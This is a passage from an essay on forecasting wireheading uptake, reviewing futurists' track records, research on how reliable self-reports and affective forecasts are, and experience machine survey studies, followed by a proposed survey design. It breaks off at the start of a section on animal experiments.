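The science fiction predictions that lead some people to trust these stories are famous because they came true. In Jules Verne's 1865 novel, for example, Americans launch three men towards the moon from Florida. Scientific American's *Science Fiction* is by a novelist who published a story about deliberately spreading false news years before the rise of Facebook but flatly denies having foreseen any of it. Isaac Asimov disclaimed prophecy too. According to the Big Issue, he told how his story predicting that nobody would climb Everest appeared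 seven months after two climbers had reached the top.

A fairer test would collect a writer's misses along with the hits. Arb Research, a consultancy, did this for Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein at the request of Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Arb gathered 475 files and scored the hundreds of predictions in them. The table gives the results from Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) for predictions about events at least 30 years away, excluding those that were ambiguous or nearly right.

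| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% |

Some of the predictions were impressively accurate. In 1964, Asimov predicted that people would read documents and books on their phone screens, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky concludes that the record is mediocre but far from hopeless. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, similarly calls the three writers neither great nor terrible.

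Arb took its predictions from the writers' essays, interviews and non-fiction books, not their fiction. The same person may forecast sensibly in an essay and then write a novel in which everything goes wrong because that is more exciting. So the scores are evidence about whether science fiction writers can think about the future, but almost none about whether events in their plots come true.

All three writers were less accurate on the kind of prediction that matters here. Arb separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. A prediction that people will neglect their families for a brain implant belongs in the second group. Together, the three writers got 110 of 216 predictions about technological capability right, or 51%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 61 correct predictions out of 173 about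 economic and cultural effects, or 35%.

The scores are rough. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time frame of the same author's dated predictions. Leaving out the ambiguous cases raises everyone's score, and Asimov's would drop from 44% to 35% if they counted as misses. Easy predictions also earned credit, such as Heinlein's that there would be no time travel. Karnofsky did not always agree with the scorers, and he admits that there is no clear benchmark for a good result.

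Different graders can reach very different answers. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil repeat his claim that 86% of his predictions came true, but a critic who checked the same list put the figure at 7%. The gap between Asimov and Heinlein is small by comparison, although Arb did apply the same procedure to all three science fiction writers.

### What stories are good for

The best defence of these stories is that they were never meant as predictions. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, science fiction almost always emphasises what could happen, and its writers seldom think of themselves as prophets. A story can serve as a long thought experiment, much as Nozick's experience machine serves as a very short one. It can also force a writer to settle details that an essay would leave vague, such as who pays for the device and what happens on the second day.

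Used like this, the five works suggest questions that a forecaster might otherwise miss:

- Niven has wireheading remove people without self-control from the population over generations. If that happened, the share of people losing control might be high at first and lower a century later, so a forecast would need a date.
- He also invented the tasp, a device that stimulates someone else's pleasure centre from a distance. Forecasts of what people would do with their own button leave out what others might do to them.
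- Soma comes in rations, from a state that wants its workers back in the morning. Perhaps whoever supplies a device would have more influence on how people use it than the users' own tastes.
- People in the Culture have almost unlimited other things to enjoy. A study could vary what else is on offer and see whether use of the device falls.
- Peer approves of his table legs because he has edited himself to approve of them. That makes endorsement a poor test for any device that can change what its owner values.

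Each of these is a reason to investigate something, but none makes the outcome in the book more probable, beyond the small shift justified by the likelihood ratio. A story cannot even establish that its outcome is possible. Banks did not have to show that a gland could deliver pleasure on demand for a lifetime without harm, and human brains may be unable to tolerate it.

Yudkowsky would object that even this modest use has a drawback. He argues that the hardest part of forecasting is narrowing a huge number of possible outcomes to the few worth considering, and that starting from a story skips this step. In his example, someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very specific scenario, which would need an enormous amount of evidence before it deserved attention. Someone who asks whether people will end up like Niven's wireheads has similarly assumed a device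 that nobody can resist, and has left out the possibility that some people would get bored with it after a month.

This objection seems right about starting from a story, but it is weaker against consulting one later. A forecaster could first list the outcomes that seem possible, with rough probabilities, and then read the novels to see what is missing. Any outcome the forecaster adds after reading *Permutation City* should start with a low probability, and only evidence from real brains and users should raise it much.

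## Weigh what people say about themselves

A commenter on muflax's LessWrong post offered "If I could, I wouldn't" as evidence about wireheading. They argued that what someone wants is roughly what they would predict of themselves if they knew themselves perfectly, so a person's own expectation of refusing should count for more than the fact that the device would activate their pleasure centres. Muflax replied that such answers were more likely to be confabulation, an explanation people make up without realising it. Muflax thought that what people do with heroin and computer games was better evidence than what they say.

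### A value, an intention or a prediction

Someone who says "if I could, I wouldn't" may be expressing a value (they don't want a life spent on the device), an intention to turn it down, or a prediction about their own behaviour, much like one they would make about a stranger. A smoker can wish she didn't smoke, plan to stop in January and expect to be smoking again by March without contradicting herself.

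A stated value is evidence about endorsement, while a stated intention is mostly evidence about uptake, because nobody gets an implant without deciding to. A prediction can be evidence about uptake, continued use or loss of control, depending on which the speaker had in mind. Someone who says "I wouldn't" is normally talking about the moment of the offer, not predicting what they would do in their second year with the device. The commenter who would refuse the device also expected not to want to stop if they did accept it, and a single yes-or-no question would have missed half of that answer.

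### Do people know why they would refuse?

In the best-known case against trusting self-reports, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often cannot tell what influenced their own choices. They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

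In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, 75 male students predicted how much electric shock they would accept in a study. Some read a reassurance that the shocks would do no permanent damage. The reassurance had no effect on the predictions, but most of the students believed that it had, or that it would have if they had read it. This shows that people can be wrong about what shaped a prediction. Nisbett and Wilson did not compare the predictions with the shock anyone actually took, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the predictions were accurate.

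They also describe research by Latané and Darley that comes closer to testing predictions. People are less likely to help a stranger in distress when other witnesses are present. Latané and Darley described their experiments to new participants and asked how they would behave alone and with others present. The participants uniformly expected the presence of others to make no difference. Someone imagining a wireheading device may similarly overlook the effect of all their friends having one.

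Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied the influence of the stockings' position to avoid looking foolish. Critics soon objected that several of the studies supporting Nisbett and Wilson's view used inappropriate statistical tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that psychologists have misread the stocking experiment. On this account, the stockings' position was a cause of the decision process and not part of it, so people could miss it and still observe their own deciding.

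The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Across five studies with 1,144 participants, the researchers had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as size or the quality of the plot. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the actual choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Other people who saw the same choices, and could earn money for accuracy, estimated the weights less accurately. This suggests that the choosers knew something about themselves that they had not simply inferred from their behaviour.

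These participants were describing a hundred choices they had just made, but people who refuse an imaginary implant have no comparable practice. A reasonable compromise is to believe the refusal and treat the reason as a hypothesis. If someone says they would refuse because the device would isolate them from their friends, the forecaster should describe a device that wouldn't and ask again, since isolation may not be the real reason. Muflax complained that people given a reversed version of Nozick's experience machine change their answers, even though the considerations they had cited stay the same.

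### Forecasting pleasure

Timothy Wilson and fellow psychologist Daniel Gilbert later studied affective forecasting, the prediction of one's own feelings. Their research popularized the impact bias, people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them.

*Be optimistic or be cautious?* gives a typical example. Participants correctly predicted that they would be happy if someone accepted their offer in an allocation task, but they overestimated how happy. In the first study, 42 people predicted an average happiness of 7.05 and later reported 6.35. The effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between averages divided by a standard deviation), was 0.64. In a second study with 96 people, it was 0.47.

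Not all forecasts are this biased. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the general conclusion that people misjudge the intensity of their feelings "too simple", because some studies find underestimates and others find accurate forecasts. *"Worse than I anticipated" or "This isn't so bad"?* found that when people forecast how they would feel while studying, they did not predict too much or too little overall. The correlation between expected and actual positive feelings was 0.72.

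*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) followed 209 people in Australia for a week. Each evening, the participants predicted the next day's mood on scales from 0 to 100. They overestimated their positive mood by only two or three points. They were less good at predicting which days would be better. When someone predicted a positive mood 10 points above their own usual prediction, their actual mood was only about 3 points higher on average.

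If the impact bias extends to wireheading, some people who accept a device will enjoy it less than they hoped and may stop using it. But the bias could also disappear or reverse, because a button could repeat its effect on demand, while a happy event competes with everything else in a person's day. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* reports that people are generally good at predicting whether an experience will be pleasant or unpleasant, and this is probably true of wireheading too. Even a perfect forecast of pleasure would cover only liking, though, and how often people press the button also depends on wanting, for which the evidence is more worrying.

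### Forecasting craving

People who are not craving something tend to underestimate how craving will affect them. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap. *Hot-cold empathy gap* attributes the idea to the economist George Loewenstein, who also applies it to pain, hunger and anger.

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes how Loewenstein, Badger and colleagues tested this in 2007 on 13 people in treatment for heroin addiction. The participants were abstaining from heroin and taking buprenorphine, a substitute. Over eight weeks, they made real choices between sums of money and an extra dose of buprenorphine. They would receive whichever they chose five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. They made some choices just before a dose, while craving, and others just after one, while satisfied.

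People who were craving valued the extra dose at a median of $60, compared with $35 for people who were satisfied. The dose, the date and the state they would be in on that date were the same in both cases, so only their current state could explain the difference.

We can't tell from the gap alone which figure was closer to the truth, because craving may have made people overvalue a future dose. But craving participants valued an extra dose available immediately at $75, more than twice the $35. This suggests that the satisfied participants were the ones who got it wrong, although some of the $75 may reflect impatience.

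Thirteen is a small sample, and the participants were choosing a medicine they already took. The result is still important because all of them knew craving well. If people with years of addiction misjudge a craving five days away, someone who has never felt one is unlikely to do better.

Smokers show a similar gap. Sayette and colleagues (2008), in *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, had smokers predict how they would respond during a later session of strong craving. The study had 98 participants in three groups, including a comparison group that went through only the craving session. Smokers who made the prediction in a neutral state underestimated how much they would value a cigarette, while those who made it during a craving were more accurate. In an experiment with 29 methadone patients, stronger craving raised what they would pay for items they associated with drugs,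 but not for other items they found equally desirable. That experiment measured current desires, not forecasts, but it suggests how a craving could lead people to neglect the alternatives they had counted on to keep them moderate.

Long-term predictions can fail badly as well. Among high school students who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% thought they might still be smoking in five years, but 43% were. Underestimating craving may explain only part of the error, since the students could also have misjudged their friends, their stress or the price of cigarettes.

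A person can also predict a craving correctly and still give in. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues describe someone who prefers abstinence but chooses the drug later the same day, because the drug is available at once while the benefits of abstinence are delayed. A single reversal like this is not loss of control. Pickard (2024) points out that a craving can be strong enough to make someone break a resolution without being irresistible.

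### How far intentions change behaviour

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) cites a 2002 review by Paschal Sheeran that found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. But the correlation may overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Someone who has gone running every week for years will intend to run next week and will probably do so, perhaps mostly out of habit.

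Thomas Webb and Sheeran avoided this problem in 2006 by combining 47 experiments. Each randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behaviour with a control group's. The treatments changed intentions by an average d of 0.66, but behaviour by only 0.36. McDermott contrasts this with a 2012 meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker effect for physical activity. In their later review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, Webb and Sheeran write that statistical simulations also suggest that changing intentions does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

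If a campaign persuaded many people to say they would refuse a wireheading device, uptake would therefore probably fall by less than their new answers suggested. The ratio of 0.36 to 0.66 isn't a reliable estimate of how much less, because most of this research is about actions that take effort, such as exercising.

Prestwich (2015) describes how Orbell and Sheeran divided people into four groups, according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. In this kind of research, most of the mismatch comes from people who meant to act but didn't. Far fewer people decide against something and do it anyway. An intention to refuse surgery should therefore be fairly reliable, since carrying it out requires doing nothing. After the operation, pressing the button becomes the easy option, because it takes only a moment, while not pressing it may take effort all day.

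### When the device changes the person judging

All these errors can affect predictions about jobs, cigarettes or exercise. Wireheading adds another difficulty, because using the device may change the desires a person reports. Someone may truthfully say on Monday that an evening with their children matters more to them than any amount of stimulation, then choose the stimulation by Friday.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such cases transformative experiences. A transformative experience teaches someone something they could not have learned otherwise and also changes their core preferences. Her standard example is becoming a parent. Paul argues that people cannot properly choose such an experience by imagining what it would be like, because they can't imagine it accurately and don't know how their future self would value it.

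*Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) tests part of this argument with a meta-analysis. It compares forecasts of happiness after transformative events, such as a serious disease, with forecasts about ordinary events, such as a football game. Both kinds of forecast were inaccurate, and those about transformative events were no worse.

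This is a useful objection to the idea that big changes are uniquely hard to imagine, but it does little to make self-reports about wireheading more reliable, since predictions about big changes can be as accurate as other predictions and still be inaccurate. The meta-analysis also concerns happiness rather than preferences. A woman could predict exactly how happy she would be as a mother and still be surprised by what she was willing to give up for her child.

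This difficulty makes a promise of moderation weak evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people would promise to use a device sparingly in a world where most users lose control, and 95% would in a world where few do. One such promise has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so it would lower the probability that most users lose control from 50% to about 49%. Asking a thousand people would not help much, because no forecaster knows the two percentages well enough to tell them apart.

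### When a refusal is good evidence

Stated refusals are still useful evidence, because someone who foresees that the stimulation would change their judgement can refuse the operation and never have to resist the craving. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80% of the people who would turn down a real offer say today that they would refuse, and that 20% of those who would accept it say the same. A stated refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of actual refusal, enough to raise the probability of refusal from 50% to 80%.

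People can also bind themselves in advance by making a later choice impossible or difficult. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The owner of an implant might ask the manufacturer for a permanent lock-out, or give the controller to someone else, much as Portenoy's patient asked her family to limit her access. A person who says "I would use it, but only with a daily limit I couldn't remove" has made a more believable forecast than someone who plans to rely on willpower.

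The weakness of binding is that people have to choose the restraint before the craving arrives. In Badger's figures, a satisfied participant who valued the extra dose at $35 might think a $50 penalty would stop them taking it, but the penalty would fail once craving had raised the value to $60. People who underestimate their cravings will tend to choose restraints that are too weak, so a forecaster should ask what the restraint is and who can remove it.

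People's reports of their values are the right kind of evidence about what they would endorse, and often the only kind. If someone says they would not approve of spending their life on the device, later heavy use does not prove them wrong. They may be using it against their own values, as many smokers do with cigarettes. Or their values may have changed, and they might now endorse their use. To tell which, a researcher needs a record of the original answer, because the user may misremember it. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment in which people changed their attitudes after writing an essay against their own views, then reported that they had held the new attitudes a week earlier.

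### How to get a better self-report

A researcher can reduce several of these problems with better questions:

1. Ask about a specific device. For example: "A hospital offers you a free, removable implant. Its button gives ten seconds of strong pleasure, as often as you like, and the effect never fades." Then ask whether the person believed the description. Another commenter on muflax's post thought people would not believe a promise of no long-term consequences, and someone who doubts the promise is refusing a different device.

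2. Ask for separate probabilities. How likely are you to accept within a year? If you accepted, how likely is it that two years later you would be using it for more than an hour a day? How likely is it that you would have tried to cut down and failed? Ask separately whether they would approve of that life. "I wouldn't" could mean a 1% chance of accepting or a 40% chance, and only a number shows which.

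3. Ask what other people would do. Someone who thinks that resisting pleasure is a sign of good character may be franker about their neighbours than about themselves. A large gap between the two answers is a reason to ask more questions. It doesn't prove that the answer about the neighbours is right, since Latané and Darley's participants were wrong about others as well as themselves.

4. Ask people who have known strong euphoria, whether from a drug, a medical treatment or an episode of mania. Record whether they also experienced craving, because one is a poor guide to the other. Where possible, ask the same person both while craving and while satisfied, as Badger did. Include people who tried a drug and lost interest.

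5. Follow up on behaviour. Until someone can ethically offer the device, researchers can test the same people on something milder. They could ask each person to predict how many hours they will spend on phone games next month, then check the phone's own records. If people who predict 10 hours typically play for 20, the researchers have measured how far this group underestimates its use of an easy reward. The error might be larger for an implant, so doubling their forecasts for the device would be a first guess and not a correction anyone has tested.

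## Read and design surveys

The best-known surveys relevant to wireheading are about a different device, Robert Nozick's experience machine. Between 10% and 87% of respondents choose the machine, depending on the wording of the offer. Using one of these figures as a forecast requires knowing which question produced it and what would change if the machine were a reward button.

### Nozick's machine

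In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked readers to imagine that neuropsychologists could float them in a tank, attach electrodes to their brains and give them any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Everything would seem real, and people would plug in for two years at a time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a second version, from 1989, in which the choice is permanent and friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines to everybody, so nobody needs to stay outside to help others.

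Nozick was arguing against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain in themselves make a person's life go better or worse. A hedonist should want to plug into the experience machine. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and took this as evidence that people care about something besides how life feels, such as living their own lives instead of having a machine live them. Many philosophers came to treat the argument as a decisive refutation of hedonism.

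Nozick's argument about what is good for people starts from the factual claim that most of them would refuse to plug into the experience machine. He did not test that claim, but it is the part of the argument a forecaster can use.

### Staying put

De Brigard (2010) reversed the question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* His students read a story, retold in The Chronicle of Higher Education, in which a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door one Saturday morning. He explains that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want him to unplug you.

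Twenty-four students read each main version of the story. When real life was a cell in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to stay. In a further version, the students learned only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay.

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they want a real life, most of the students should have chosen to leave for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that both kinds of answer come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still attributes the refusals to status quo bias, together with an aversion to risk.

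The samples were small. With 24 people, a result of 50% is compatible with a true rate of about 31% to 69% among similar students. De Brigard also didn't ask the same students Nozick's original question, so we can't tell how much the reversal changed their answers. The prison figure is the easiest to misuse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality but omits that reality in this scenario meant prison, which would put most people off whatever they thought of machines.

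Status quo bias also affects real choices. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap it for the other. About 10% swapped. Random assignment would give about half the students the item they liked less, so about half would have swapped if the first gift had made no difference.

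The philosopher Dan Weijers then tried to write a fairer question. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven versions of the scenario each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 16% said they would plug in.

In the version at the other extreme, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. He must now choose one life or the other for good, and the student ticks what would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else. This time 54.5% chose the machine. (Later articles give the sample as 82, but 54.5% of 82 is not a whole number of people. A note in the original paper gives 77, which fits.)

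*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) splits the rise into steps. Cleaning up the wording added 16 percentage points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger a half-and-half past added another 12. The last step seems fairly reliable because Weijers found the same gap in 2011, when 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a half-and-half past and 48% of 93 chose it for an ordinary stranger.

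Philosophers who want to know what is good for people have reason to remove status quo bias from the question, but forecasters have reason to leave it in because it would also affect how people respond to a real offer. The bias favours refusing the implant before surgery and keeping it afterwards, once it is part of the owner's normal life. Nozick's question is therefore the better model for whether people would accept an implant, and De Brigard's is the better model for whether owners would ask a surgeon to remove it.

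### Losing other people

De Brigard's students may not have been irrational, because anyone who unplugs in his story loses every friend and relative they have known, and wanting to keep them is not a bias. Basil Smith made this objection in 2011 and ran his own surveys. In one version, people who returned to reality had to build new relationships from nothing, and in another, they found all their friends and relatives recreated for them.

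Smith surveyed a broader group than students, from two countries. 71% chose the machine when returning meant starting again, compared with 59% in De Brigard's closest version. Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships probably made status quo bias look larger than it was, but thinks some of the effect remains.

Weijers presented two new surveys at a workshop in 2018. The source is a set of slides from the talk, so it deserves less trust than a published paper. Respondents imagined that it was 2062 and that they could accept a permanent place in a machine they had already tried once. Their time in it had been vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life and free of illness and disability, though it included some struggle and grief. In the machine they would meet improved copies of their favourite people but nobody real. Of 140 American online workers, 42% answered that accepting was the best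 thing to do for themselves.

Another 101 people read the same offer, but were also told that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and were out of reach for good. Of this group, 68% accepted, 26 points more than among those who read the original offer. That gap is too large to put down to chance, although with samples of this size the true difference could be anywhere from about 14 to 38 points.

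Weijers infers that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the data don't support a claim that precise. The share of people who would stay out of the machine fell by nearly half, from 58% to 32%, but this doesn't measure how much any of them values reality. He also calls the first survey a clean version of Nozick's original, but its scenario seems to favor the machine because it adds freedom from illness, a large bonus that Nozick did not offer.

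Uptake may depend on how many people have already accepted. A survey that asks each person to imagine being the first to accept could therefore underestimate uptake in a population where half of each person's friends already have. The effect should be weaker for a reward button than for a sealed machine, because friends with implants can still spend time with people who don't have them, if they want to.

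Weijers also tested which traits predicted willingness to plug in. In the first survey, acceptance was more common among people who were interested in virtual reality, had felt depressed in the past week, or scored high on a measure of closed-mindedness. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, which he calls "fishing" on his own slide. Out of 20 traits that have no effect, one on average will pass the usual 5% test by chance. Neither depression nor interest in virtual reality predicted acceptance in the second survey. The link with depression is still only a hypothesis, but if confirmed it would matter a great deal for predicting who ends up with an implant.

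### Distrust, pills and philosophers

Some people who refuse the machine are imagining a different machine from the one described. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers judged that 34% of the students who turned down Nozick's version had not accepted some part of the scenario. Some worried, for example, that the machine would break down. He attributed another 10% of the refusals to an overactive imagination because those students called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia reasonably objects to that label, since the artificiality of life in the machine was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

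A philosopher asking whether pleasure is the only good can ignore people's fear that the implant would break down, but a forecaster has to count it because it would lead many people to refuse surgery. That fear would tend to fade as people met others whose implants worked, so a survey taken before a device exists may predict the first year of use better than the tenth.

The means of delivery seems to matter too. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and found that 29% accepted the machine and 53% accepted the pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the two offers differ in more than delivery, because someone who takes the pill still sees the real world and only feels better about it.

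That warning makes the pill scenario more useful here, because a wirehead also stays in the real world and feels better, or at least feels something. The 53% figure is therefore a closer guide to wireheading than any figure for the machine. The pill still differs from wireheading because it requires no brain surgery and gives people no button that they might be unable to stop pressing.

Training in philosophy does little to make the answers more reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Löhr (2018) gave several versions of the experience machine thought experiment to philosophers and non-philosophers, and that the philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Among those who preferred reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had ignored or embellished part of the scenario.

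The largest sample also comes from philosophers. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed them on whether they would enter the experience machine. Its *Survey Results* lists 1,642 answers. About 13% leaned towards yes, 77% leaned towards no, and 10% gave another answer. The organisers' first draft asked whether it is rational to enter, according to Daily Nous' *Input Sought on New Questions for Upcoming PhilPapers Survey of Philosophers*. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that they chose "would you" because Nozick had asked it that way, and left readers to fill in the details of the machine.

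The 1,642 philosophers were not all answering about the same machine, and many had read in a textbook that the right answer is no. A large sample reduces random error, but it doesn't fix either problem.

### Rowland's objection

Several philosophers used the new surveys to defend hedonism. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, summarises their argument that the widespread preference for reality Nozick relied on disappears when researchers vary the scenario.

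Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that this does not follow. Boris's life in the machine is far more enjoyable than his real one, so someone could believe that living in reality is good in itself and still choose the machine for him because they think great pleasure is better. De Brigard's results fit this view, because the share who chose to stay in the machine fell from 87% to 50% when real life became pleasant.

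To test it, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and had no status quo to return to. Of 81 online workers, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the survey badly flawed because respondents could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. But Rowland asked respondents to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. If most had been indifferent, about half should have picked the machine.

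Weijers and Nicholls (2018) raise a harder objection to answer, which they call the freebie problem. If two lives are equally pleasant and only one is real, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest suspicion that reality matters should choose it. On this reading, a 90% preference for reality shows only that people give it some weight, which could be very small.

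To make a forecast, researchers need to know how much pleasure people would give up for a real life. They would have to vary the amount of pleasure on offer and find the point at which people change their minds. A survey that offers equal pleasure on both sides can't measure this, and neither can a single survey with a large difference in pleasure. Weijers and Nicholls suggest having people rate each life from 1 to 10, which also allows a tie.

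### From the machine to a reward button

The electrodes in Nozick's experience machine simulate a whole life, while a reward button supplies only a feeling. Some people who would enjoy the machine would find the button empty, so surveys about the machine might overestimate how many people would use a button. They might also underestimate it, because some of the main reasons for refusing the machine don't apply to a button, which doesn't deceive its owner or cut them off from their children. We do not know which effect is larger.

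Many of the surveys also ask what people should choose, not what they would choose. Weijers told respondents to ignore the effects on their family, friends and dependants, and to pick the best thing for themselves. A mother might truthfully answer that the machine would be best for her, yet never consider accepting it. The 42% in his first survey is an estimate of how many people think the machine would be good for them. How many would accept it would also depend on the effects he told them to ignore.

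None of these questions can measure loss of control. In most of the scenarios the choice is for life, so nobody has to keep deciding whether to stop.

Surveys are also subject to hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. Economists usually study it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they do pay, and the stated amounts tend to be higher. A forecaster can't simply apply a correction from that research, because people may exaggerate what they would pay for a clean river to seem public-spirited, but play down their interest in a pleasure implant to avoid seeming weak.

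When most people say they would refuse, the forecast depends mainly on how many of them would actually refuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 16% say they would accept and 84% say they would refuse. If half of the first group and a tenth of the second would actually accept, uptake is 16.4% (8% + 8.4%), which matches the survey only because the two errors nearly cancel. If 30% of the second group would accept, uptake is 33%.

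Smith objected that survey respondents do not face a real decision or the emotions it would bring. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm respondents may be better judges of what is valuable, which is a fair defence of using the surveys in philosophy. It also grants that their answers do not indicate what people would choose in front of a real machine.

Pairing the imaginary question with a real choice can narrow the gap. A plan filed with the AEA RCT Registry (2023), where economists register experiments in advance, describes such a study. Participants choose between two prizes for a stranger, Alex: a pair of economics books with genuine handwritten notes from their authors, or the same books with fake notes. Alex prefers the genuine notes but could never tell the difference on his own. Participants decide how much of Alex's bonus to give up so that he gets the genuine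 notes, both when he will learn which he got and when he won't. They also answer an unpaid yes-or-no question about entering an experience machine.

Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports results from what appears to be the same experiment. For 42% of participants, Alex's welfare did not depend on what he believed. For 22% it depended only on what he believed, and for 29% it depended on both his beliefs and the facts. So at least 71% gave some weight to the facts when money was at stake. This supports Nozick's view that people care about more than how things seem. It is much weaker evidence about wireheading, because the money was someone else's and nobody had to turn down any pleasure.

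### A model questionnaire

Besides describing a specific device, a survey on wireheading should change one feature of the offer at a time, so that a difference between the answers has only one possible cause. Here is a base version:

> A hospital offers you a free brain implant with a button. Each press gives you ten seconds of strong pleasure, and the effect does not fade with use. You can press it for up to an hour a day. You stay awake, you always know the implant is causing the feeling, and you can work and see people as usual. Thousands of people already have one, and it has worked reliably for ten years. A surgeon can remove it whenever you ask. Would you accept?

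The researcher then varies four features and assigns each respondent one combination at random.

| Feature | Versions | What the contrast identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Reward button; implant that raises mood on a timer; implant that supplies simulated experiences | Button against timer: the effect of having pleasure on demand. Button against simulation: the combined effect of a richer experience and a break with reality |
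| Reversibility | Removable; permanent | How much acceptance depends on being able to change one's mind |
| Cap | One hour a day; no limit | Whether fear of overuse outweighs the appeal of more pleasure |
| Whose choice | You; a stranger of your age, with similar work and family | How far people expect others to choose differently from themselves |

All three devices are implants, so fear of surgery can't explain a difference in acceptance between them. If a cap raises acceptance, some respondents want it to protect them from themselves, and a forecaster should expect lower uptake of an unlimited device among people who think ahead. If a cap lowers acceptance, respondents mainly want more pleasure and see little danger. If acceptance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret because the two groups could cancel out. Asking respondents why they chose as they did would help separate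 the groups.

In the stranger version, the researcher should ask whether the stranger *would* accept. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris, which changes both the person choosing and the question. Even with matching questions, comparing answers about oneself and a stranger cannot show which is more accurate. It can only reveal a gap that needs explaining, perhaps by people's embarrassment about their own interest.

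Three devices and three features with two versions each make 24 combinations. With 1,200 respondents, only 50 people see each combination, but 400 see each device and 600 see each version of a feature. Comparing two groups of about 400 would detect a difference between 40% and 50% acceptance about four times in five. Testing whether one feature changes the effect of another, such as whether a cap matters more for a permanent implant, would take roughly four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

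After the main question, everyone who was asked about themselves should answer a few more:

1. Leaving aside the effects on other people, would accepting be the best thing for you? Comparing this with the first answer separates "should" from "would" in the same person.
2. Would you accept if most of your friends already had one? This tests whether uptake would feed on itself.
3. Suppose you have had the implant for a year and it has worked as described. Would you have it removed? If 30% would accept it but 70% would keep it, a single offer says little about how many people would end up owning one. The question is suitable only for the removable versions.
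4. Did you believe the description? If not, which part?

The researcher should report the results with and without the people who did not believe the description. Excluding them gives a better estimate for a device that everyone trusts, while including them gives a result closer to what would happen in the first months of sales.

Researchers should list the contrasts in the table in a public plan before collecting data. They can still explore whether depressed or lonely respondents accept more often, but they should label those results as exploratory and test them in a second sample.

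The questionnaire mainly measures whether people say they would use the button, not how they would behave after a month of pressing it. To learn how many of the refusals to believe, a researcher would have to observe the same people making a real choice about a milder device.

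## Judge what animal experiments show

Animals are the only healthy subjects that researchers have routinely given free control of their own reward circuitry. Popular accounts of the experiments usually leave out where the electrode was and what else the animal could do, and both can change the result.

### From an open field to a lever

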